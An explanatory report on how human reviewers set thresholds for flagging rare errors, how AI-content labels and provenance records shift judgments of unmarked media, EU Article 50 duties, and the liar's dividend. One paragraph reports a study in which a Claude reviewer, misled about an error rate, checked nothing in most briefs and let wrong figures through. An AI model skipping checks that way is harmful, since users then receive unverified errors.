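Even when errors are rare and the reviewer is diligent, a stricter threshold for querying items can be the wrong choice if a missed error is much worse than a needless query. In the opening example, keeping the old, looser threshold for the newer system's 10,000 items would catch 40 more errors but add about 810 needless queries. The stricter threshold is better only if a missed error is less than about 20 times as bad as a needless query. Missing a clumsy sentence in an internal memo is much less serious than that, but missing a case of ketoacidosis is far more serious, because a needless query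 takes the physician perhaps a minute and the miss could kill a child.

As machines make fewer errors, a miss must be worse relative to a false alarm for a neutral threshold to be ideal. It must be 9 times as bad when 10% of items are wrong, 49 times when 2% are, and 999 times when 0.1% are. At some error rate, then, a strict threshold for flagging items is again best, even when the mistakes are fairly serious. But reviewers are poorly placed to find that rate. They spend time on every needless query, while someone else usually suffers from a miss, and people tend to adjust their thresholds less for how serious an error would be than for how likely it is.

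## Ways to correct a reviewer's threshold

An organisation whose reviewers miss too many rare errors can make them more willing to report errors in several ways, but most of these add false alarms. The simplest approach, making people search more thoroughly, has mostly failed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list attempts that made people wait before answering, showed them the display in two halves, or used an eye tracker to point out areas they had not yet looked at. None of these reduced the low-prevalence effect. Filming people as they searched made them more accurate in general but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets.

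Taylor and colleagues did remove the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the object that most resembled the target, without asking whether a target was present. But people then pick a harmless object whenever there is no target, which is nearly always the case when targets are rare. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which people decided whether the object they had picked was the target, and the effect returned. Much of the effect seems to come from that yes-or-no decision, which a reviewer cannot avoid.

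### Planting known targets

Airports can increase how often screeners see weapons by adding fake ones. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was a test. Becker and colleagues write that agencies use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners, and that in the United States those who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain. Detection rates rose in airports that adopted it compared with those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Because the performance data are classified, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the fake threats.

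Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students who looked for a letter T among Ls. In the first of four experiments, 102 students judged 250 ordinary displays without feedback, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In another block, the experimenters added 50 "probe" displays with feedback. For some students, the probes all contained a T and were scattered among the ordinary displays. For the others, the probes came in a single burst halfway through, and half contained a T. The scattered probes raised the overall share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%, and the burst raised it to about 17%. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without probes, with no noticeable increase in false alarms.

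These experiments can't quite establish that probes reduce misses without adding false alarms. In the fourth experiment, probes raised the share of targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%. If students had started with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a looser threshold alone could have produced that gain while raising false alarms only to about 1.5%, a change easy to overlook. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′ or c.

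Their eye-tracking experiment is better evidence that probes do more than loosen the threshold. Thirty-two students looked for either a T or an O, and four-fifths of the probes contained the same one of those letters. Without probes, students never looked at the target in 17.8% of the displays that had one. With probes, this fell to 12.5%, and students looked first at the items that resembled the more common probe. They did not inspect more items before giving up, and they were not detectably better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

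This also limits what probes can do. In the second experiment, when every probe contained the same letter, students became no better at finding the other one. In the fourth experiment, the more common probe letter became easier to find with or without feedback on the probes, but the less common one became easier to find only for students who got feedback. People who got no feedback missed about 30% of the probes, and a probe they miss can't make targets seem more common.

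### Bursts and catch trials

An older method is to give reviewers bursts of frequent targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a weapon, without feedback. Ten times along the way, they also searched a burst of 40 bags, half of which contained a weapon, and learned whether each answer was right. They missed no larger a share of the weapons in the 1,000 bags than in the bursts. However, they raised more false alarms, since their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, and the bursts gave them 40% more bags to search.

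Later studies of cytologists and newly trained airport screeners also found a looser threshold and a higher d′ after a burst. But the effect fades within a few dozen items, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts. The kind of extra target also matters. In the 2007 work, a tool that appeared often helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

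Chen and Howe wanted an effect that would not fade and would require no extra labour. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. Chen and Howe proposed giving each image to one reader and filling the time saved with catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They told participants what the extra images were for, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

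Chen and Howe ran two experiments, each with 34 participants, some as first readers and others as reviewers of the first readers' reports. In the first, participants looked for a faint T against visual noise. Catch trials raised the hit rate and probably the false-alarm rate, with only weak evidence of a better d′. In the second, the targets were blurred discs that imitated malignant tumours. The hit rate rose again, but the false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe had hoped to follow up with a clinical trial but advised against one after seeing these results.

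The two procedures also counted reports differently, but this can't explain the catch-trial procedure's extra false alarms. Double reading required two of three people to report a target, while the catch-trial procedure required the first reader and at least one of two reviewers to report it. If each person independently flagged 10% of the healthy images, double reading would wrongly flag 2.8% of them and the catch-trial procedure 1.9%.

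Becker's results probably differ from those of Chen and Howe's second experiment because of the material. A T among Ls is hard to find but easy to recognise, so people who expect more Ts find more of them and rarely mistake anything else for one. A blurred disc on a cloudy background is hard to recognise even for someone looking straight at it, and people who expect more discs also mistake more shadows for them. Planted targets should therefore cause few false alarms when reviewers miss things by overlooking them, but many when reviewers see them and can't tell what they are.

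### Feedback about errors, appeals and pay

Telling people that they miss too much also makes them report more, even when it isn't true. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), 60 people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Four times during the session, the experimenters told one group that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. Both figures were invented. This group missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than people who got no feedback, while d′ did not change significantly. Another group, told they were doing better than average, performed like the people without feedback.

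In a second experiment, the experimenters tried the obvious fix, which was to give feedback on both kinds of mistake. They told 20 people that they were missing too many cancers and raising three times as many false alarms as most people. This group raised more false alarms than 20 people who got no feedback, and did not miss significantly fewer cancers. The warning about missed cancers may have worried them more than the one about false alarms, but the experiment did not test this.

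Appeals to conscience had mixed results. People who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer rare letters than people who did not, but the same pledge made no difference with mammograms. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people looking for cancer may already be trying hard. Yet people who first read a passage on the dangers of misdiagnosis missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral one, with no detectable rise in false alarms. These comparisons had 20 people in each group, so they could easily have failed to detect a modest rise.

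Employers could also pay more for catching rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people look for three objects at once. Half the displays contained one of them, and the three objects accounted for 70%, 20% and 10% of those displays. Points earned entries in a £25 lottery. In one experiment every correct answer earned two points, and in another the rarest object earned seven and the most common earned less. People missed the rarest object most often in both experiments, but the gap was smaller when finding it earned more points. The comparison is exploratory because it sets one group of 36 recruits against another. Earlier research on rewards is also divided. One team found that rewards completely restored detection of rare targets, while others found that rarity had a stronger effect than pay.

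At a 2% error rate, the 49-to-1 ratio worked out earlier would apply to pay too, so reviewers' bonuses would have to be very lopsided. People also tend to adjust their thresholds too little in response to payoffs, as the dot-counting experiment showed.

### Changing the mix of feedback

Employers can also loosen reviewers' thresholds, without false feedback or bonuses, by choosing which items to give feedback on. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labeling medical images. Such labels are often used to train AI.

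The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blast cells. Two-thirds of the images represented a customer's unlabelled material. Participants got no feedback on these images, 20% of which showed blast cells in every version of the contest. The remaining third had known answers, which participants learned after each response, and only these images counted towards the prizes. Blast cells appeared in 20% of the feedback images for about half the participants and in 50% for the others, so the balanced feedback raised the share of blast cells in the whole contest only from 20% to 30%. Within each group, about half the people answered yes or no, and the rest used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

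With 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blast cells in the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the healthy ones. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer and wrongly flagged more, and the two error rates were much closer. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. Among 1,000 images with 200 blast cells, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point catches two more blast cells, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point wrongly flags eight more healthy cells.

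Epping and colleagues also corrected the probabilities after people had given them. If p is the stated probability, the corrected one, f, comes from

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The left side is the logarithm of the corrected odds. A higher β raises every estimate, and a higher α makes estimates more extreme. The feedback images have known answers, so the researchers could choose the α and β that fitted each person's record best. They then averaged the corrected estimates of nine people for each image and fitted the formula again to the averages. The table gives the results for people who got 20% feedback.

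| Label | Blast cells missed | Healthy cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no answers | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected one by one and averaged | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, average corrected again | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting individuals' estimates did roughly what the ideal rule recommends, although Epping and colleagues describe it as making the prevalence effect more extreme. The midpoints of the error-rate ranges in the top row give a d′ of about 1.47. At a 20% base rate, an ideal judge with that d′ who considered both errors equally bad would miss 58% of blast cells and flag about 5% of healthy ones. The correction made people's probability estimates more accurate, and most blast cells were so hard to recognise that an accurate estimate was below 50%. An organisation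 that wants to miss fewer blast cells can keep the corrected estimates and flag every cell above, say, 20%.

The average needed a second correction because it understated the nine people's combined evidence. When several people with partly independent evidence each think a blast cell is fairly likely, it is more likely than any one of them thinks. About three-quarters of the images with an average estimate of roughly 29% to 43% were blast cells. With α at 1, a β of about 1.7 would turn an average of 36% into 75%. After the second correction, the group's d′ was about 3.2, more than twice an individual's, and its threshold was close to ideal.

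The researchers then trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on images left out of the training. The networks largely reproduced the labels' errors. Yes/no labels from people with 20% feedback missed 28% of blast cells, and networks trained on those labels missed 24%. Of the networks trained on these people's labels, those that learned from the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest. However, the networks' probabilities were less accurate than those in the labels, so a network may need a correction of its own.

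Epping and colleagues advise organisations to keep two sets of items with known answers. One should contain targets at their real rate, to measure how well reviewers are doing, and the other can contain more of them, to keep thresholds where the organisation wants them.

### Pooling several people's judgments

Voting cancels errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that people share. Suppose everyone sees similar evidence in an image, with some random variation, and applies the same strict threshold. As the group grows, the random variation matters less, so the majority's decisions become more consistent but no less strict. Eventually, the majority reports an image only if the evidence that everyone sees exceeds the threshold.

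In the deepfake experiment by Josephs and colleagues, the majority verdict still worked because the average person caught slightly more than half of the rare deepfakes. If the deepfakes had been slightly rarer or more convincing, a majority vote would have started to increase misses.

An organisation can correct a shared threshold by requiring fewer votes to flag an item. At a 10% base rate, Epping's students each missed 51% of targets, so a majority vote of seven could not help. If each student also wrongly flagged 5% of non-targets and their errors were independent, a group of seven that needed only two votes would miss about 7% of targets and wrongly flag about 4% of non-targets. Real groups would do worse, because people tend to miss the same difficult items.

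That overlap may be why the evidence on double reading is mixed. Chen and Howe cite the 2007 work, in which a second searcher tended to miss what the first had missed, but Kunar and colleagues cite their own 2021 experiment, in which two readers missed fewer rare cancers than one. A second reader helps most when the two miss different things, which is less likely when they share a strict threshold.

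### Automated alerts

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is software that marks suspicious areas in a medical scan. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes earlier laboratory work in which people without medical training missed very few of the cancers that CAD had marked. They also showed what researchers call over-reliance, missing more cancers than people without the software when CAD marked the wrong place or nothing at all, and raising more false alarms when it marked healthy tissue.

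Kunar and Watson tried to reduce over-reliance on computer-aided detection (CAD) with warnings. A mild warning that CAD could be wrong had no effect. A strong warning with an instruction to ignore the marks reduced false alarms, and correct marks still helped people. On images that CAD had marked wrongly, the strong warning also reduced misses, the more serious error, when half the mammograms contained a cancer, but not when only 10% did.

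In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks with a message beside the image. Their 152 participants each judged 300 mammograms.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 20 | 10 |
| No cancer | 90 | 180 |

The alert read "Cancer Present" for some participants and "Cancer Likely" for others. Two of the four versions also showed a message such as "Cancer Absent" on images without an alert. Participants missed the fewest cancers when the alert read "Cancer Present" and other images carried no message. False alarms did not differ detectably between versions. Participants generally still relied too much on the software, and more so when every image carried a message, perhaps because "Cancer Absent" gives people a reason to stop looking. Those who saw "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images and no message on the rest missed more of the cancers with an alert than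 of those without, and this result remains unexplained. The experiment had no group without software, so it can't show that any of these alerts is better than none.

Some of what researchers call over-reliance may be sensible. In this experiment, the odds of cancer were four times as high on images with an alert as on those without one. An ideal reader would therefore require less evidence to report cancer on images with an alert and more on the rest, and so would miss more of the cancers that the software missed. Participants did not know how accurate the software was, so they could only guess how much to adjust their thresholds.

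Only 20 of the 110 alerts were right, a predictive value of 18%, although the software caught two-thirds of the cancers and wrongly flagged only a third of the healthy images. Participants used the alerts critically, since on average 61% to 68% of their own reports were right. At a base rate of 1%, only 2% of the same software's alerts would be right, so anyone who checked them would again face a low base rate. For half the alerts to be right at a 1% base rate, the software could wrongly flag no more than about 0.7% of healthy images.

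AI reviewers can misuse base rates too. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model check financial briefs drafted by another Claude model, with the costs of checking and of missed errors stated in its instructions. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer usually checked either every figure or none, and it switched close to the rate at which a full check became worthwhile. When they gave 3% and the true rate was 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the 40, compared with none when it had the true rate. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified did not solve the problem. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts were AI-written and varied the stated share of AI texts. When that share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or about 2.77.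 The log-odds of models with only their initial training on text rose by less than this, and those of most models further trained as assistants rose by more.

### Which remedies suit errors and which suit authenticity

People decided whether a machine had made something only in the deepfake experiment, and none of the experiments involved looking for mistakes in AI-written work. Applying most of the remedies to either task is therefore an inference. The inference is stronger for error checks because an employer controls what its reviewers see, can plant mistakes in otherwise sound work, and can tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

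If 2% of 1,000 items contain an error, adding about 307 items with planted errors would raise the share to 25%, the level in Becker's first experiment. Reviewers would have 31% more items to check, and someone would have to remove every planted error before the work went out. The organisation would learn its reviewers' miss rate for the planted errors, to within about five percentage points if the rate is near 30%. It could then give reviewers feedback based on real results instead of the invented figures that Kunar and colleagues used.

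The planted errors would have to resemble the ones that current models make. Blatant mistakes are easy to invent, but reviewers who practise on them may get no better at finding subtle ones, just as students who saw only Ts in the probes got no better at finding Os. It would be better to plant errors that earlier reviewers let through and customers later reported. Planting should work best for errors that are unmistakable once a reviewer looks, such as a figure that differs from its source. For matters of judgment, such as whether a summary is misleading, reviewers would probably also query more work that is sound, as people did with the simulated tumours.

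Authenticity checks are more like the tumour case. A viewer can usually find the face in a portrait easily and has to decide whether it is real, so a looser threshold will mean more accusations against genuine work. The same methods can work in the other direction for a content moderator who already flags too many real photographs. The employer can add genuine photographs to the feedback items and tell the moderator whenever one is wrongly rejected, which moderators otherwise seldom find out. The employer can take the photographs and generate the images itself, so it knows the correct answers, but it would have to replace the generated images with every new image generator.

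Ordinary viewers have no employer to choose their feedback, but a platform can still adjust how it uses their reports, much as Epping and colleagues corrected the averages. It could measure how often users flag items of known origin and use that to set the number of flags that triggers a closer look. The share of machine-made items in this sample should be about the same as in the feed, or the correction will use the wrong base rate. The method also depends on users judging independently. If they can read one another's comments first, a hundred flags may provide little more evidence than the first few.

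## How labels and provenance records change the judgment of unlabelled content

If a picture carries a reliable statement of where it came from, people don't have to judge whether a machine made it. Such provenance information includes labels, watermarks and signed records of how someone made and edited an item. Some of it marks machine output, and some certifies genuine photographs and recordings. Neither kind covers everything, so people still have to judge unmarked items. Those items are more likely to be genuine when machine output is marked, and more likely to be machine-made when genuine items are certified.

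### How marks work and where they disappear

The most familiar mark is a visible label such as "AI-generated" on a post. The person uploading the post can add it, or the platform can add it after recognising the file as machine-made. Platforms mostly recognise these files by machine-readable marks that the AI system left in them. Some marks are metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture. Others are watermarks, which are patterns in the picture that software can detect but people cannot see. Google developed a watermark called SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the company's partners in this work.

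A genuine photograph can carry a signed record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are called Content Credentials. A camera that supports the standard stores details of the capture with the file, computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has since changed the picture or the record. Editing software can add its own signed entries. AI generators use the same standard to declare that their output is machine-made, so a viewer has to read a Content Credential to know whether the image is a photograph or machine output.

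LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) point out in *Unspectacular Feed* that a valid signed record can support a claim about an item's origin without establishing that its content is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing an AI image.

Metadata vanish when someone takes a screenshot, and platforms that do not support the standard may strip them (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). Watermarks are harder to lose than metadata because they are part of the picture, though heavy editing can defeat them. Someone who wants to deceive can also choose a generator that adds no marks.

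In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested how well platforms use these marks (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files contained standard machine-readable marks. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The rate was 82% on Instagram, 63% on YouTube, 59% on TikTok and 41% on X. TikTok and YouTube say they read C2PA metadata, yet neither labelled the OpenAI files that carried it.

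The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. If platforms treat a camera's signed record the same way, photographers who certify a picture will often lose the proof when they post the picture.

### What a missing mark means

Suppose 40 of 100 items are machine-made. If 70% of those carry labels, the 72 unlabelled items include 12 machine-made ones, or 17%. If there are no labels but half of the genuine items carry credentials, the 70 items without credentials include all 40 machine-made ones, or 57%.

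More generally, let p be the base rate of machine output among all items, L the share of machine-made items that carry a label, and G the share of genuine items that carry a credential. If nobody applies either mark wrongly,

odds that an unmarked item is machine-made = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − L) / (1 − G)]

When L and G are equal, they cancel, so a missing mark provides no information. The next table shows what happens when only one approach is used and the overall base rate is 40%.

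| Share of relevant items marked | Unmarked items that are machine-made, labels only | Unmarked items that are machine-made, credentials only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 43% |
| 50% | 25% | 57% |
| 90% | 6% | 87% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 98.5% |

A rational viewer should barely react to a missing mark when adoption is 10%, but at 90% should presume that an unlabelled item is genuine, or that an uncertified one is machine-made. Increases in adoption matter most when it is nearly complete, because the odds depend on how much remains unmarked. Raising label coverage from 0% to 10% cuts the odds that an unlabelled item is machine-made by a tenth, while raising it from 90% to 99% cuts them by nine-tenths.

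To see how this affects mistakes, take the judge from earlier sections, who has a d′ of 1.29 and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. This judge trusts every mark, knows the base rate among unmarked items, and uses the ideal threshold for them.

| Marks in use, per 100 items | Machine-made items accepted as genuine | Genuine items called machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 |
| Labels on 70% of machine output | 9 | 2 |
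| Credentials on 50% of genuine items | 8 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 3 |

Labels reduce both kinds of mistake, but they also make machine output rare among unlabelled items. Each unlabelled machine-made item now has a 73% chance of passing as genuine, up from 37% without labels. Credentials leave the number of false accusations at about ten, but all of them are now made against the 30 genuine items without credentials, so the risk to each of those items doubles from 17% to 34%.

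### How labels affect belief in other images

Real viewers seem to adjust their judgments in the direction this arithmetic implies, but only slightly. In an April 2025 experiment reported in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts. Six contained AI-generated or AI-altered images that had circulated on social media, and six contained genuine news photographs. One group saw no labels. For each person in the other two groups, the researchers labelled a random three of the six AI images, using "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Everyone rated whether the event in each image had taken place, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

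The "AI-generated" label lowered an image's rating by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.093, or 0.28. The researchers could not distinguish the two effects. Among people who saw labels, ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), which is about a fifth of the direct effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this an implied authenticity effect, because people appear to treat the absence of a label as a sign that an image is real.

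Some increase was justified because labelling half of the AI images left only three AI-made images among the nine unlabelled ones, reducing the AI-made share from 50% to 33%. A viewer who knew this and was otherwise undecided about an image should have raised the probability that it was genuine from 50% to 67%. The average rating rose by only about two points in a hundred, but nobody had told the participants how many images were AI-made or what share of those had labels. Seeing labels may also have made them more suspicious by reminding them that AI images were present, as warnings about deepfakes made voters more suspicious of real videos in experiments by Ternovski and colleagues.

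The harm would come from people trusting AI images that had escaped labelling, and the evidence for that is weak. Genuine photographs gained a statistically significant 0.024, while unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which was not significant. The difference between the two gains was not significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their study was too small to settle the question.

They compare their result with a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues of fact-checking warnings on headlines. In that study, headlines without a warning gained about a third as much credibility as flagged headlines lost. The gain disappeared when the experimenters also added "Verified" tags to some headlines. This fits the formula above, since a missing warning is weaker evidence that a headline is true when true headlines have their own tags.

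### When people read a label as "false"

A label describes how an image was made, but viewers also use it to judge the claim posted with the image. Höltervennhoff and her co-authors tested this in a survey of 1,354 people in the EU and the United States, also in April 2025. Each person judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Twelve posts had AI images and twelve had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, and another saw labels on every AI image. A third group saw a third of the images mislabelled, with no label on four of the AI images and an AI label on four of the human-made ones.

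The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

| Image | Claim | Belief in the claim when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Lower |
| AI-generated | True | Lower |
| Human-made | False | Higher |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

Labels made people only slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images, which they did 84.9% of the time with labels and 82.1% without. With labels, people also doubted more of the true claims with AI images and believed more of the false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when images were labelled (d′ of 0.41, compared with 0.47 without labels), though the difference was only just statistically significant.

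The design made this outcome likely because AI images accompanied true and false claims equally often. A label therefore provided no information about the claim, and treating it as a sign of falsehood could only cause mistakes. In the German experiment, the AI images came from fact-checks and the other photographs showed real events, so a label was good evidence that an event had not happened. Real feeds probably fall between these two cases. If honest publishers use more AI illustrations, reading "AI-generated" as "false" will mislead people more often.

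People in the third group still used labels to decide which claims to believe, even though some labels were wrong. A label was only twice as common on AI images as on human-made ones, so it deserved much less weight than in the group with perfect labels. Yet when Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 other people before the survey, many said that seeing mislabelled images would make them lose confidence in the system. Outside a discussion of mislabelling, people may not notice it, because they rarely learn which labels were wrong.

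Half of the focus-group participants worried more about unlabelled AI images than about genuine images wrongly labelled as AI. A few reasoned that a genuine picture is easier to defend because others may have photographed the same event. One group disagreed, fearing that wrong labels on historical photographs could lead people to question whether well-documented atrocities had happened.

### How much machine output carries a label

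The best evidence on current coverage is the second part of the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. In late August 2026, they collected 10,722 posts from the same four platforms by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", plus a few terms about AI. Three of the researchers then examined 500 of them by hand. Of 141 posts that contained AI-generated or 3D-rendered material, 58% carried a platform label or a visible mark in the picture.

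A smaller share of deepfakes had labels on subjects where a mistake could matter more. Searches for politics, war, disasters and similar subjects found 43 posts that the researchers classed as deepfakes, based on their reading of EU guidance, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. Deepfakes in the 500-post sample had a median of 160,000 views.

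By these figures, a missing label is currently only weak evidence that a post is authentic. The 43 deepfakes made up 11% of the 400 posts from those searches, and the share among unlabelled posts was about 8%. Someone who is reassured by a missing label on a war video is relying on a difference of about three percentage points. Both shares are probably too low, because the researchers counted only clear cases. Still, labels would have to be far more common on deepfakes before their absence meant much.

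Viewers can also overlook labels that exist. About 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

Labelling seems to be improving. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a June 2025 audit, found labels on 42% of AI content on TikTok in one round of data collection and 59% in another, and on only three of 13 AI posts on Instagram. An upload test earlier in 2026, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, found that Instagram labelled 14% of AI files, compared with 82% in September. The tests used different generators and the audits sampled different posts, so differences in method may explain part of the apparent improvement.

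No comparable figure seems to exist for genuine photographs with signed records. Social media platforms strip so much metadata that viewers there should assume, for now, that a missing credential means almost nothing.

### What Article 50 requires

Most of the new legal duties concern machine output. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks in the images, audio, video and text their systems generate. Deployers, those who use these systems professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

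The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk AI until 2027 and 2028, allowed a much shorter delay for marking AI output. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported the end of that grace period on the day it ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Rijsbosch's upload test took place during the grace period, so it does not show how well providers have complied since.

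The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, describes how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties. It explains that signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in the Act. The code calls for several layers of machine-readable marking, which is sensible because the platforms in the upload test removed most metadata but some other marks survived. The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organisations that had signed by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Marking now extends to text as well. Uuk (2026) reported in August, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's writing.

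Full compliance with Article 50 would still leave some machine output without a visible label. People who post deepfakes for purely personal reasons do not have to disclose them, although the file should still carry the provider's machine-readable mark. AI text on public matters needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Minor edits such as cropping or colour correction need no label either. Article 50 does not directly require large platforms to label what users upload. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one measure they can take against risks to elections, public security and other areas.

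China has also required both visible labels and metadata since September 2025, and it penalises people who remove labels or mislabel human work as AI-generated. California requires the providers its law covers to embed hidden marks in generated images, video and audio and to offer visible ones. Marking rules like these should lower the base rate of machine output among unmarked items. Cameras and other recording devices first produced for sale in California from 2028 must offer to embed provenance information in what they capture, with the option on by default. This should raise the base rate, because fewer camera recordings will be unmarked.

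### Whether incomplete marking does more good than harm

Supporters of labels can point out that people judge poorly without them. In most of the recent studies Ramos reviewed, researchers concluded that people could not reliably tell machine output from human work. Even when only some items are labelled, people no longer have to judge those items themselves. In the invented example, labels on 70% of machine output cut the judge's mistakes from about 25 in 100 to about 10, even though the judge trusted unlabelled items more.

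The German results also favour labels on average. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the AI images that carried them by about 0.092 and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.019. If unlabelled AI images gained the full 0.019 whatever share of AI images was labelled, labels would lower belief in AI images overall once they covered more than about 17% of them. Rijsbosch's audit found higher coverage than that, even for deepfakes on sensitive subjects.

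Labels can improve judgments on average but worsen them in the cases that matter most, because people who mean to deceive have the strongest reason to avoid labels. Suppose 400 of 1,000 items are machine-made and 40 of those are deliberate deceptions, which never carry labels. Labelling 70% of the machine-made items would reduce the number of them that the ideal judge accepts from 148 to 87, but would increase the number of deceptions accepted from 15 to 29. Labels would do this judge more harm than good if accepting a deception were more than about 11 times as bad as any other mistake. A judge who knew that could stay suspicious of unlabelled items on sensitive subjects, but would give up some of the benefit of labels.

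Labels can also discourage honest people from disclosing that they used AI. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. One creator LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed had used AI to extend pictures to fit a magazine layout and did not disclose it. The creator considered the edits minor and expected that, if they were disclosed, viewers would assume AI had generated the whole post and scroll past. If many creators reason this way, labels will cover less machine output, and viewers will have less reason to trust unlabelled content.

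Credentials carry a different risk for people with genuine work. Someone with an old phone cannot sign a photograph, and neither can the owner of a family archive. A witness filming soldiers may have good reason to remove a record that could reveal who filmed them. If credentials become common, viewers may start to suspect all material that lacks them.

How much a viewer can infer from a missing provenance record depends partly on where the item comes from, because some sources can be much more likely than others to attach one. If a news agency gives all its staff cameras that sign their pictures, an unsigned picture from one of them is unusual, and an editor should ask the photographer for the original file. The editor should read almost nothing into an unsigned picture sent by a stranger through a messaging app. Ordinary viewers usually can't make this distinction, because a feed mixes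 pictures from both sources and the platform may have removed their records.

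## How genuine recordings come to be dismissed as AI-made

A person caught on camera can benefit from other people's doubts about whether recordings are real. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. The liar falsely dismisses genuine evidence as fabricated and keeps the support or reputation they would otherwise have lost. This works only if the audience mistakes the genuine recording for a fake, which is more likely when people need less evidence to judge a recording fake.

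### Why a recording counts as evidence

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis explains how fakes can make genuine videos less informative. On his account, a video is informative about an event only to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it did not. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) recounts Fallis's comparison with snakes. Some harmless king snakes look much like venomous coral snakes. The more king snakes there are in an area, the less a predator can learn from a snake's colouring, even when it is facing a coral snake.

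Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be:

odds that the event happened = odds beforehand × (chance of such a recording if it happened / chance of such a recording if it did not)

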